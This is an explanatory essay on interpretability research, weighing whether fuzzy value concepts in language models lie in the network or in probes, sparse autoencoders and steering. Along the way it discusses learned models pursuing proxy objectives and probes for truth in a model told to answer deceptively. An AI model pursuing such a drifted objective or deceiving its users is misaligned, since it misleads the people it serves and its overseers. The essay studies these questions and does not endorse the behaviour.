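# Are blurry value concepts in the network or in the interpretability tools?

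## What would it mean for a network to hold a value concept imprecisely?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of them look for where value concepts such as harm, honesty, fairness and moral good show up in a model's internal numbers, then try to read off or change those concepts. The results are often fuzzy. A detector for harm confuses some harmful texts with harmless ones, part of the internal numbers remains unexplained, and changing one concept also changes others. The fuzziness could come from the network's own concept (the network reading) or from the method used to study it (the tool reading).

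*The Inner Alignment Problem* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), part of the series *Risks from Learned Optimization*, gives one reason why it matters in practice which explanation holds. Training selects a network only for outputs that score well on the developers' chosen objective, so a network that ends up pursuing an objective of its own may pursue a somewhat different one. The paper calls such a network approximately aligned when the two objectives are nearly the same function and the remaining gap arises because the network has to represent the training objective internally. If the network cannot represent that objective perfectly, even its best-aligned version will be off by the approximation error.

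"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes approximate alignment, where the learned objective is a slightly inaccurate version of the intended one, from proxy alignment, where it is a different objective that correlates with the intended one during training. In its example of proxy alignment, a cleaning robot tries to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner and later discovers that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source. An approximately aligned robot would pursue clean floors, but by a slightly wrong standard of clean.

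The argument is conceptual, and it is an open question how well today's language models fit the picture of a system with one inner objective. A weaker version assumes only that some internal variable for harm governs which requests a model refuses. Errors in that variable would then cause errors in the model's behavior. If the variable is sound but the measurement of it is blurry, the model will behave as intended, but auditors will raise false alarms and miss real problems.

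### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called the hidden state or activation. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

The idea that concepts correspond to arrows goes back to a regularity in older word models. Subtract the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king", and the result is close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender had an arrow of its own. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It treats a hidden state x as a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

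x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here fⱼ is the direction for concept j and aⱼ is its strength. The hidden state for a mildly dishonest sentence in French would contain a large multiple of the French direction and a small multiple of the dishonesty direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is popular, but it is unclear how far it holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that networks store all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they store some of them linearly. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features stored linearly. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that every claim should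 specify a single feature, model, layer and dataset. For example, "the model represents harm linearly" cannot be tested without specifying which layer, which texts and what counts as harm.

Language models also appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the use of such directions is called superposition. It has a cost. Suppose a researcher reads concept i by taking the dot product of the hidden state with some reading vector bᵢ, scaled so that bᵢ·fᵢ = 1. The result is

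bᵢ·x = aᵢ + (the sum of aⱼ(bᵢ·fⱼ) over all other concepts j)

The sum at the end is interference, the part of this concept's score that comes from other concepts. If the reading vector for "lie" has a dot product of 0.2 with the direction for "embarrassment", then a text with embarrassment at strength 3 and no lie in it still scores 0.6 for lying.

Leaks between concepts stay small as long as few concepts are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a network needs. With m concepts and at most k of them active in any text, reading every concept to within a fixed error by dot products takes roughly k² log m dimensions, while non-linear recovery takes only about k log(m/k). At sizes in between, the hidden state can determine the strength of every concept exactly even though no set of linear readers can read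 them all accurately. An imprecise linear reading is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the state is imprecise.

### Probes, dictionaries and steering

The simplest tool is the difference-of-means vector. Researchers collect texts that show a concept and texts that lack it, record the hidden states, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean hidden state with the concept) − (mean hidden state without it)

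A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the same hidden states. It computes p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p serves as the probability that the concept is present. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average of

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

over the examples, with c equal to 1 for texts that show the concept and 0 for the rest. Confident mistakes cost the most. The points where p equals one half form a flat sheet through the space, and that sheet is the boundary of the concept as far as the probe is concerned. For a graded concept, a linear regression on ratings takes the place of the classifier.

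The two methods can return different directions from the same data because the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two clouds of points, while the probe's weights depend on what best separates them. Both are usually fitted to little data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 generated texts with the concept and 50 without it, following an earlier benchmark. With only a hundred points in thousands of dimensions, many different flat sheets can generally separate the two groups perfectly. With probes, the symptom is a blurry boundary, where texts land close to the sheet or on the wrong side of it.

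A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels. It is a model that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large stock of vectors while using only a few of them at a time. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so z is a long list of mostly zeros. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one vector of the stock. The stock as a whole is the dictionary, its members go by the name of features, and x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. Training minimises

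‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

where λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The penalty is often the sum of the entries of z. A different design, which *Position* (2025), an argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, also describes, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries. For a sense of scale, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses dictionaries of 65,536 vectors on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compares limits of 32, 64 and 128 active features per token.

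What x̂ misses is the reconstruction error, x − x̂, the second symptom. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

An FVU of 0.2 means that the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation in the hidden states. FVU weights variation only by size, so a small component that determines whether a model refuses a request barely affects it. The training loss also has no term for whether a feature matches a human concept or a unit that the network itself uses, so a feature is primarily a vector that helped with compression.

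Steering changes a hidden state while the network runs. Writing h for the hidden state at a chosen layer,

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction from any of the tools above and α is the strength of the push. Fan and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to go wrong. In under-steering the concept fails to appear in the output, and in over-steering the model no longer gives a coherent answer to the prompt. Side effects on other concepts are the third symptom, and the interference formula shows one way they can arise. Adding αv changes the reading of every other concept j by α(bⱼ·v), so an overlap too slight to notice at low strength grows in proportion as the push gets harder.

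### Imprecise compared with what?

A network holds a value concept imprecisely, relative to some reference, when the internal variable that drives its behaviour does not separate cases that the reference separates. The reference is usually human judgement, such as ratings of how harmful a text is, but it could also be a written policy.

The clause about behaviour matters because a network may contain information that it does not use. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (a concept becomes readable from the hidden state) from its use (later computation depends on it to produce the output). A probe tests formation. A model could represent how people judge harm in enough detail to answer exam questions about it, yet its refusals could still depend on a much cruder variable. By the definition above, that model holds the concept of harm imprecisely, even if a probe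 reads the detailed representation accurately.

The reference causes trouble too, because people's own concepts have fuzzy edges. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* divides into relative and absolute ones. Whether a boy is obese may be unclear by eye but become clear once his mother calculates his body mass index, so his case was borderline only relative to a way of checking. A case is absolutely borderline if no possible method could settle it, and then the question itself is incomplete. Much of the dispute over blurry concepts in networks is about which kind of unclarity a researcher is looking at.

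*Vagueness*, Paul Égré's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, models "tall" with a threshold that varies from one judgement to the next, spread around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On that model, a man of 181 cm counts as tall about 58 per cent of the time, one of 185 cm about 84 per cent, and one of 195 cm almost always. A network that switched from "not tall" to "tall" at exactly 180 cm would be imprecise despite its sharp boundary, because it would treat 181 cm and 195 cm alike. A network whose internal variable followed the smooth rise in probability would be as precise as the model allows, even though a probe would show a wide band of uncertain cases.

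An ambiguous word has several separate meanings that the reader must choose among, whereas a vague word has one meaning whose application is unclear in some cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. The word is also vague, because even after somebody has settled on emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a given remark qualifies. Ratings that mix the meanings will look noisier than the judgements behind them. Asking about each meaning separately can remove that noise, but not the vagueness within each meaning.

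### Four sources of blur, on a scale of lies

Suppose a hundred people rate how serious various lies are, from mild ones like praising a dull dinner, to padding a CV, to telling a buyer that a car with bad brakes is safe, to investment fraud. Researchers fit a linear probe to a model's hidden states to predict the average rating, but the probe gives some of the lies nearly the same score. This could have at least four causes.

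People themselves may hold the concept vaguely. In *Community standards of deception*, the psychologist Emma Levine finds that people judge deception ethical when they think it prevents unnecessary harm, which depends heavily on circumstances. One participant, quoted in the Chicago Booth Review, wanted the truth about an outfit while still at home and able to change, but dreaded hearing it once out for the evening. Levine also documents cases where the person telling the lie finds it acceptable and the person hearing it does not. If this vagueness is the source of the blur, the probe will give unclear results on the same lies that raters disagree about, and a rater who sees a case again a month later may well score it differently. A better tool would not remove the blur, and removing it from the network would require choosing between people's conflicting judgments.

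Alternatively, the network blurs the concept. Raters agree that the brakes case is far worse than the CV case, but the variable that governs the model's response takes the same value for both, and the model helps with the sales pitch as readily as it polishes the CV. It might still rank the two correctly when asked, for the reason already given about formation and use. Only this case fits the definition of imprecision.

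A tool with the wrong form can make a precise concept look blurry in the same way. Suppose the network places eleven lies at equal distances along a half circle, from the mildest to the gravest, and the probe measures their positions along the straight line between the two ends. With a radius of 1, the probe puts the two mildest lies 0.05 apart and neighbours in the middle 0.31 apart, although the network separates them equally well. More data will not help, because evenly spaced points on the arc are unevenly spaced along any straight line.

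Finally, the tool may have the right form but be poorly fitted. If the frauds in the training set come from court records and the white lies from chat messages, a difference-of-means vector will point partly towards seriousness and partly towards long sentences in legal English. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns of this problem in contrast sets that differ in length, syntax or answer format. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, make the general point that other factors co-occurring in a limited dataset can contaminate the direction. They can measure this in artificial data by the cosine between the recovered direction and the true one, but nobody knows the true direction in a real model. If the test lies come from the same sources as the training lies, the probe will score well in testing and then fail on a fraud proposed in a text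 message. Better-matched examples would fix this, so it is the easiest source of blur to rule out.

Several of these can be at work in the same result, and interference from superposition can't be assigned neatly to either the network or the tools. The overlap between two directions is in the network, but whether it blurs the network's own use of a concept depends on how later layers read the hidden state. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and a non-linear activation to a linear probe gives it little extra capacity. A single neuron has roughly these components, so a neuron that picks out "lie" should suffer much the same interference from "embarrassment" as the researcher's probe. Over several layers, however, the network could in principle correct the interference with a longer calculation, and the probe would then show a blur that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

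## When a probe finds a blurry boundary, whose blur is it?

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) asked whether language models keep concepts apart internally about as well as people do. They chose three pairs of topics that are increasingly hard for people to tell apart. Anyone can distinguish computer science from lines of Shakespeare, distinguishing information security from the theory of computation takes some expertise, and even trained annotators disagree about which speech is hate speech. They ran 100 sentences from each class through OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Google's older and much smaller BERT-large, then averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence to represent it as a single point.

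Their main measure is a separability ratio:

R = (average distance between sentences of different classes) / (average distance between sentences of the same class)

Distance here means cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two points. If R is 1, a sentence is as far from its own class as from the other.

Two classes can share a centre and still differ in shape, for instance if hateful tweets bunch together along a direction in which other tweets spread out. To check for this, Ponde and colleagues reduced the states to the 50 directions of greatest variation and compared the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which record how each class spreads:

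F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / ½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖)

They shuffled the class labels 1,000 times to see how large F gets by chance, which gives the p-values below.

| Pair | R (GPT-OSS / BERT) | F (GPT-OSS / BERT) | p-value for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | < 0.001 in both |
| Information security, theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | < 0.001 in both |
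| Hate speech, other speech | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

For hate speech, the separation almost disappears in both models, and the difference in shape is marginal in one and consistent with chance in the other. Adding a classification instruction before every tweet did not help, and F fell to 0.389 in GPT-OSS (p = 0.058) and 0.483 in BERT (p = 0.165). Ponde and colleagues suggest that an identical prompt pulls all the states towards a shared region, but they did not test this separately.

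They conclude that a classifier for an ambiguous task may have to learn a boundary that the underlying states do not clearly contain. They call the findings indicative and note that poor separation does not make classification impossible. Both cautions are warranted, because blur in the network is only one of several possible explanations for a ratio of 1.012.

### The tweets and their labels

Grimminger and Klinger (2021) collected the tweets around the 2020 US presidential election for *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*. In the first round of labelling, two annotators agreed on which tweets were hateful or offensive no more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of −0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two rounds of discussion and longer guidelines raised kappa to 0.73, and a new pairing of annotators then reached 0.62. A single annotator then labelled the whole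 set.

The label covers offensive as well as hateful tweets, and the guidelines count nicknames such as "Dementia Joe". Ponde and colleagues' examples of hate speech include "Worship of dictator trump." and a tweet asking, with a swear word, for good reasons to vote for him. Most definitions of hate speech would exclude both. A network with a sound concept of hate speech should place these tweets next to the harmless ones, and it would then score badly on the ratio for classifying them correctly. Grimminger and Klinger also fine-tuned a BERT model on their labels, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of only 0.53 on the hateful class. Only about one in nine tweets was hateful, so the low score could reflect a lack of examples as much as inconsistent labels.

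The 200 tweets also all concern one election and come from one platform, whereas Shakespeare and computer science differ in vocabulary, period and sentence structure as well as subject. Ponde and colleagues chose similar texts on purpose, so that differences in style wouldn't be mistaken for hatefulness. But this means that, compared with the academic pairs, the tweets involve both a vaguer concept and more similar texts. Comparing pro-Trump with pro-Biden tweets from the same collection would have helped to separate these two effects. Support for a candidate is fairly clear-cut, and the fine-tuned BERT recognised it with F1 scores of about 0.9. If that pair also had a ratio near 1.01, the measure would be insensitive to differences within a topic.

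### Why distances between classes are a weak test

There are good reasons to expect such insensitivity. Suppose both classes spread equally in all d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres lie δ apart. For states of similar length, cosine distance is proportional to squared distance, which gives

R = (2d + δ²) / 2d = 1 + δ²/2d

GPT-OSS-20B has d = 2,880. With centres four standard deviations apart, a flat cut halfway between them would put about 98 per cent of sentences on the correct side, yet R would be only 1.003, because variation along the other 2,879 directions far outweighs the separation along the one useful direction. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the same ratio can imply a less accurate boundary. If the variation behaved as though it filled only 50 dimensions, a ratio of 1.012 would put the centres 1.1 standard deviations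 apart, and the same cut would get about 71 per cent right. The measured ratio is therefore compatible with both a nearly perfect boundary and a poor one. The covariance test has a related weakness, since it discards any direction outside the 50 with the most variation.

Training a probe finds the useful direction instead of averaging over all of them. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The probe reached 0.997 on English prompts held out from training. Prompt length alone scored 0.534, so length does not explain the probe's result.

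The best layer to probe also depended on the comparison prompts. It was layer 13 of 28 with obviously harmless prompts and layer 23 with the look-alikes. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), probes for self-harm content worked best at 93 to 97 per cent of the network's depth. Ponde and colleagues examined only the final layer, which they name as a limitation.

Probes built from averages can fail where fitted probes succeed. Balani and Panda cite a study by Schwarz in which a difference-of-means probe scored at least 0.996 when harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, but only 0.590 to 0.690 on pairs matched by topic. The two studies used different prompts, so the gap between the fitted probe's 0.997 and 0.690 is only a rough guide to how much fitting helps.

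For hate speech itself, the evidence is mixed. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that a linear probe on an unmodified embedding model came within two points of the fine-tuned version on one dataset, but a smaller fine-tuned model beat the probe on two others. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) classified posts by their nearest class average, which worked about as well as the models' own classifiers. Those models had already been trained for hate detection or content moderation, so the result doesn't show how well class averages would separate hate speech in a general-purpose model.

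Balani and Panda also found a boundary that did collapse. Their English-trained probe scored 0.990 on look-alike prompts in Spanish but 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. They attribute the drop to a weaker representation of harm in languages with little training data, and show that translation quality can't account for all of it. But they never fitted a probe to Amharic examples. The model may distinguish harm in Amharic along a somewhat different direction, in which case the blur would come from the English-trained probe.

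A much broader study better supports the view that the blur is in the network. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used crowd-sourced moral judgements of everyday actions to examine 23 open-weight models. For each of ten categories, such as care and harm, they averaged the hidden states of the most typical actions. Ideally, the averages for opposed categories would point in opposite directions. Those for sanctity and degradation did, with a mean cosine of −0.75, but those for care and harm had a positive cosine in 18 of the 23 models. Within a category, an action's closeness to the average correlated only modestly with how typical people found it, with rank correlations that averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. Even the best trained linear probe explained only about a third of the variance in ratings of care and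 harm (R² of 0.34).

Some of that weakness must come from the ratings, because Li and colleagues used entries with one annotator each. If two annotators' ratings of the same actions correlate at 0.4, even a perfect predictor of the average opinion could explain only 40 per cent of the variance in one person's ratings. We can't calculate this ceiling from single ratings. Care and harm also both concern people in need or in danger, so their averages may overlap for the same reason as the tweets.

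### When a middling score is the right answer

Part of the disagreement between raters is not random but comes from the texts themselves. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict from a comment's text alone how much its ratings would vary. The correlation between predicted and actual variance reached 0.45 for hate speech, 0.39 for offensive language and 0.31 for toxicity. One example is a comment that condemns men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three raters found it inoffensive, while two gave it the highest score for offensiveness, probably because it repeats the names.

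A good probe should reproduce the split among raters. If a share q of raters calls a text hateful, averaging the probe's training loss over the raters replaces the yes-or-no label with q, and the loss is lowest when the probe's output equals q. If 60 of 100 people call a comment hateful, the ideal output is therefore 0.6. An auditor who expects every text to fall clearly on one side of the boundary will see blur in a score so close to it, but the score matches the raters' split exactly. Replacing the 100 votes with a majority label of "hateful" would penalise the probe for that score.

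A single score still can't capture everything about a split. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 average 1, and so do six ratings of 1, but the first text divides people and the second strikes everyone as mildly offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore define an opposition index from the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

It equals 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. A network would need at least two numbers to represent both the average rating and the spread, and a researcher who fitted a probe only for the average would miss the spread.

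It is still partly unclear whether models track such splits. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with human coders mostly on texts that also divided the coders, but that finding concerns the models' outputs. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used linear regressions to predict people's uncertainty about general-knowledge questions from models' hidden states. Human-like uncertainty was easier to detect in the hidden states than in the models' output probabilities, although knowledge questions may be a poor guide to moral ones.

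The same check on hate speech needs many ratings per text, which the election tweets lack. The corpus that *Rating the Raters* (2026) draws on would suit it better, because it has 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each, on ten items that range from disrespect to calls for genocide. Researchers could check whether a probe gives middling scores to the comments that split raters, as it should if the blur comes from people's own concept of hate speech.

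### Probes that read what the network doesn't use

A probe can also find a clean boundary that reveals little about the network, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Researchers who probed language models for grammar in the 2010s ran into this problem early. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect it. Alongside the real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they gave the probe a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed but randomly chosen label. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

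They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored about the same on the real task (97.3) but 92.8 on the control's random labels, so its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about the model. Probes were slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second, which suggests that part of the first layer's advantage came from memorising words.

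*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random labels make an unnatural test, because each word always has the same label and a probe does best by simply memorising them. The objection has more force for values, because whether a sentence is harmful rarely depends on one word. Datasets in this field are also often small. Balani and Panda had 450 prompts and 3,584 dimensions, so a flat boundary could fit even random labels, which makes accuracy on the training examples uninformative. Testing on new examples exposes pure memorisation, but not reliance on a cue that both sets share.

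Even a probe that passes these tests may read something the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked whether factual statements were true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to break its score into contributions from individual features:

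w·h ≈ the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over all features i

Here w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is a feature's vector and fᵢ is its strength. They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

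| What they removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by probe weight and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features with the highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction does matter to the model. But the features with the highest probe weight affected answers only half as much as features high on both rankings, while shifting the probe's score three times as much. This suggests one way a probe can create blur. Each feature that the probe weights heavily but the model doesn't use adds variation to the score that doesn't reflect the model's behaviour, so two statements that the model treats alike can end up on opposite sides of the boundary. The study covers one model and one layer, and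 the autoencoder missed about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states. Its interventions also didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

### Directions that drift

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the boundary can also reverse. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers to basic questions, then measured a margin, the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a couple of reversed answers, the margin turned negative. The same reversal occurred with a probe trained on ethical questions.

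These probes may have learned which answer the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, forcing it to work in both settings. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's margin held up for general facts but inverted for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

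Under the tool reading, the probe is mislabelled as a truth probe because it tracks something like "what the current speaker would assert". That matches the truth on ordinary questions, and the network may represent truth stably along another direction. Several results fit this reading. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's scores swung with the role, while a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved them. Lampinen and colleagues themselves favour role play over a change of belief as the explanation.

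On the network reading, no stable record of truth governs what the model says. If imprecision is defined by behaviour, the fall to zero supports this reading, because the variable behind the answers stopped separating true claims about chakras from false ones. But a model that still represented the truth while playing a role would give the same answers. To choose between the readings, researchers would need to find a direction that stays stable through the conversation, then test whether later computation depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues could not test for that dependence, because they read the hidden states only after the answer had appeared. In a separate experiment, they steered the model before it answered, along a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely.

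Drift of this kind can also look like blur. Suppose that, along one direction, correct answers score +3 and wrong ones −3 at the start of a conversation, and the reverse at the end. If a researcher pools equal numbers of examples from both stages, each class averages zero, so the difference-of-means vector has no component along that direction, even though the boundary was sharp at each stage.

### Values that probes tell apart

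Probes don't always find value concepts blurry. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity, discipline and rest, in six open-weight models. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about each value and 400 unrelated ones. The six models explained each sentence in their own words, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each word of the explanations was to the value, from 0 to 6. The probes learned to predict these ratings from hidden states, and performed best in the middle layers.

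Zhang and colleagues then applied every probe to texts about every value, and the probes consistently scored texts about their own value higher than texts about the others. This held for abstract explanations like those in the training set, for stories about concrete events and for the reasoning behind decisions. Steering suggests that the models also use the probes' directions. Pushing along one changed whether a model judged an event relevant to the value and which of two actions it chose. It had no visible effect on judgements about the abstract explanations, where the models were already too close to certain to shift much.

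The probes may have succeeded partly because GPT-4o had to name the value in every relevant sentence of the training texts. A probe could get some cases right by looking for the word "curiosity". This would help less with stories that show a value without naming it, so the probes' success on events is stronger evidence than their success on explanations. The more serious limit is that the ten values are easy to tell apart. Patriotism and rest have about as little in common as Shakespeare and computer science, so a network could separate them by subject alone. Courage and recklessness would be harder to separate, as would discipline and mere obedience, because each pair shares a subject. People also start to disagree about pairs like these, as they did over the election tweets.

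## What is in the part of a network's state that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild?

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder could find value concepts that nobody thought to test for, but it never rebuilds the network's hidden states exactly. Researchers call the missing part dark matter. If a fifth or a third of a network's state is unexplained, the network may store its concepts messily, but that depends on what the missing part contains.

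In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the reconstruction error itself. They examined 329 published SAEs from Gemma Scope (for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs rebuild more easily. This left about 247,000 hidden states. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

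### Predicting the error from the hidden state

Their first regression predicts how large the error will be on a given token:

‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a·x

The regression, which learns a single direction a, accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in error size, although the fit was weaker in the first and last few layers. The token's identity, the length of the hidden state and the number of active features all predicted error size much less well, except in the first few layers, where token identity was the best predictor.

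The second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

This task is harder, and the share of variance explained ranged from 15 to 72 per cent. The share fell as dictionaries grew wider and as they used more features per token.

A linear map can predict the error that comes from a concept missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary has no vector for blackmail, the error on a text involving blackmail contains the blackmail direction, scaled by its strength. A linear map can read that strength from the hidden state, subject to some interference, and write out the scaled direction. Errors on concepts that the dictionary does include can be nonlinear, because many SAEs apply a threshold to each feature. If the threshold is 0.5, a feature with strength 0.6 passes through intact and one with strength 0.4 becomes zero. The error is then 0 at strength 0.6 and 0.4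 at strength 0.4, and no straight line through the origin fits both points.

The linear part contains more than the length that SAEs tend to lose when they rebuild a state. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the originals. If B only corrected this, its predictions would point the same way as x, with a cosine near 1, but the actual cosine was about 0.5.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

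Adding the linear prediction to the SAE's output leaves a remainder that neither can explain. Engels and colleagues call its share of the variance the nonlinear FVU:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

At the two middle layers with the most SAEs to compare, this quantity stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 features to about a million, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. The total error kept falling. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, Engels and colleagues fitted the total as a function of the dictionary's width W:

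FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The formula splits the error into three parts. The term that shrinks as the dictionary width W grows is the error due to absent features, which a wider dictionary would learn. The constant 0.186 is the error that remains at any width. An estimated 0.122 of it is nonlinear error, and the other 0.064 is linear error.

| Dictionary width | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
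|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

Halving the share of absent features takes a dictionary about nine times as wide, and getting the total down to 0.20 would take about 16 million features. The bottom row is an extrapolation well beyond the data, so the exact limit is uncertain. The evidence that the nonlinear part is constant is also weaker at other layers. At the four further layers that Engels and colleagues checked, this part fell somewhat as dictionary width grew, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

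Their explanation starts from the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, with a dense component for anything that doesn't break down into a few active directions. The error then has three sources:

error = absent features + dense component + introduced error

Introduced error comes from inaccuracies in the features an SAE has learned, such as a slightly misplaced vector or the wrong strength. Widening the dictionary reduces only the error from absent features, so the total falls towards a floor. Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error, while the linear part is mostly absent features and the dense component.

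They tested this on artificial hidden states whose make-up they knew. They took an SAE's output and passed it through the SAE again with some of the features masked, adding random noise to the input to imitate a dense component and to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the matching noise, and at most 0.14 with the other kind. But when they built the artificial states from random vectors instead of SAE features, the method failed even without noise. The split therefore depends on the assumption that real hidden states resemble sums of SAE features.

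If the assumption holds, much of the dark matter comes from the tool. Absent features are concepts that a larger dictionary would include, and introduced error isn't in the network. The dense component is in the network, but a component can be always active without being imprecise.

### Is the nonlinear part really the autoencoder's doing?

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the nonlinear part differs in kind from the linear part. One tested how well a linear function of a vector can predict its squared length. This should work for sums of features like the following. Suppose a state x is built from two perpendicular, unit-length features, f₁ and f₂, where f₁ is either off or on at strength 3 and f₂ is either off or on at strength 4. Set a = 3f₁ + 4f₂. When both features are on, a·x = 9 + 16 = 25, which is the squared length of x. When only f₁ is on, a·x and the squared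 length are both 9. For real hidden states, the linear prediction was almost perfect. It worked notably less well for nonlinear error than for linear error, which suggests that nonlinear error isn't simply a collection of features the SAE has yet to learn.

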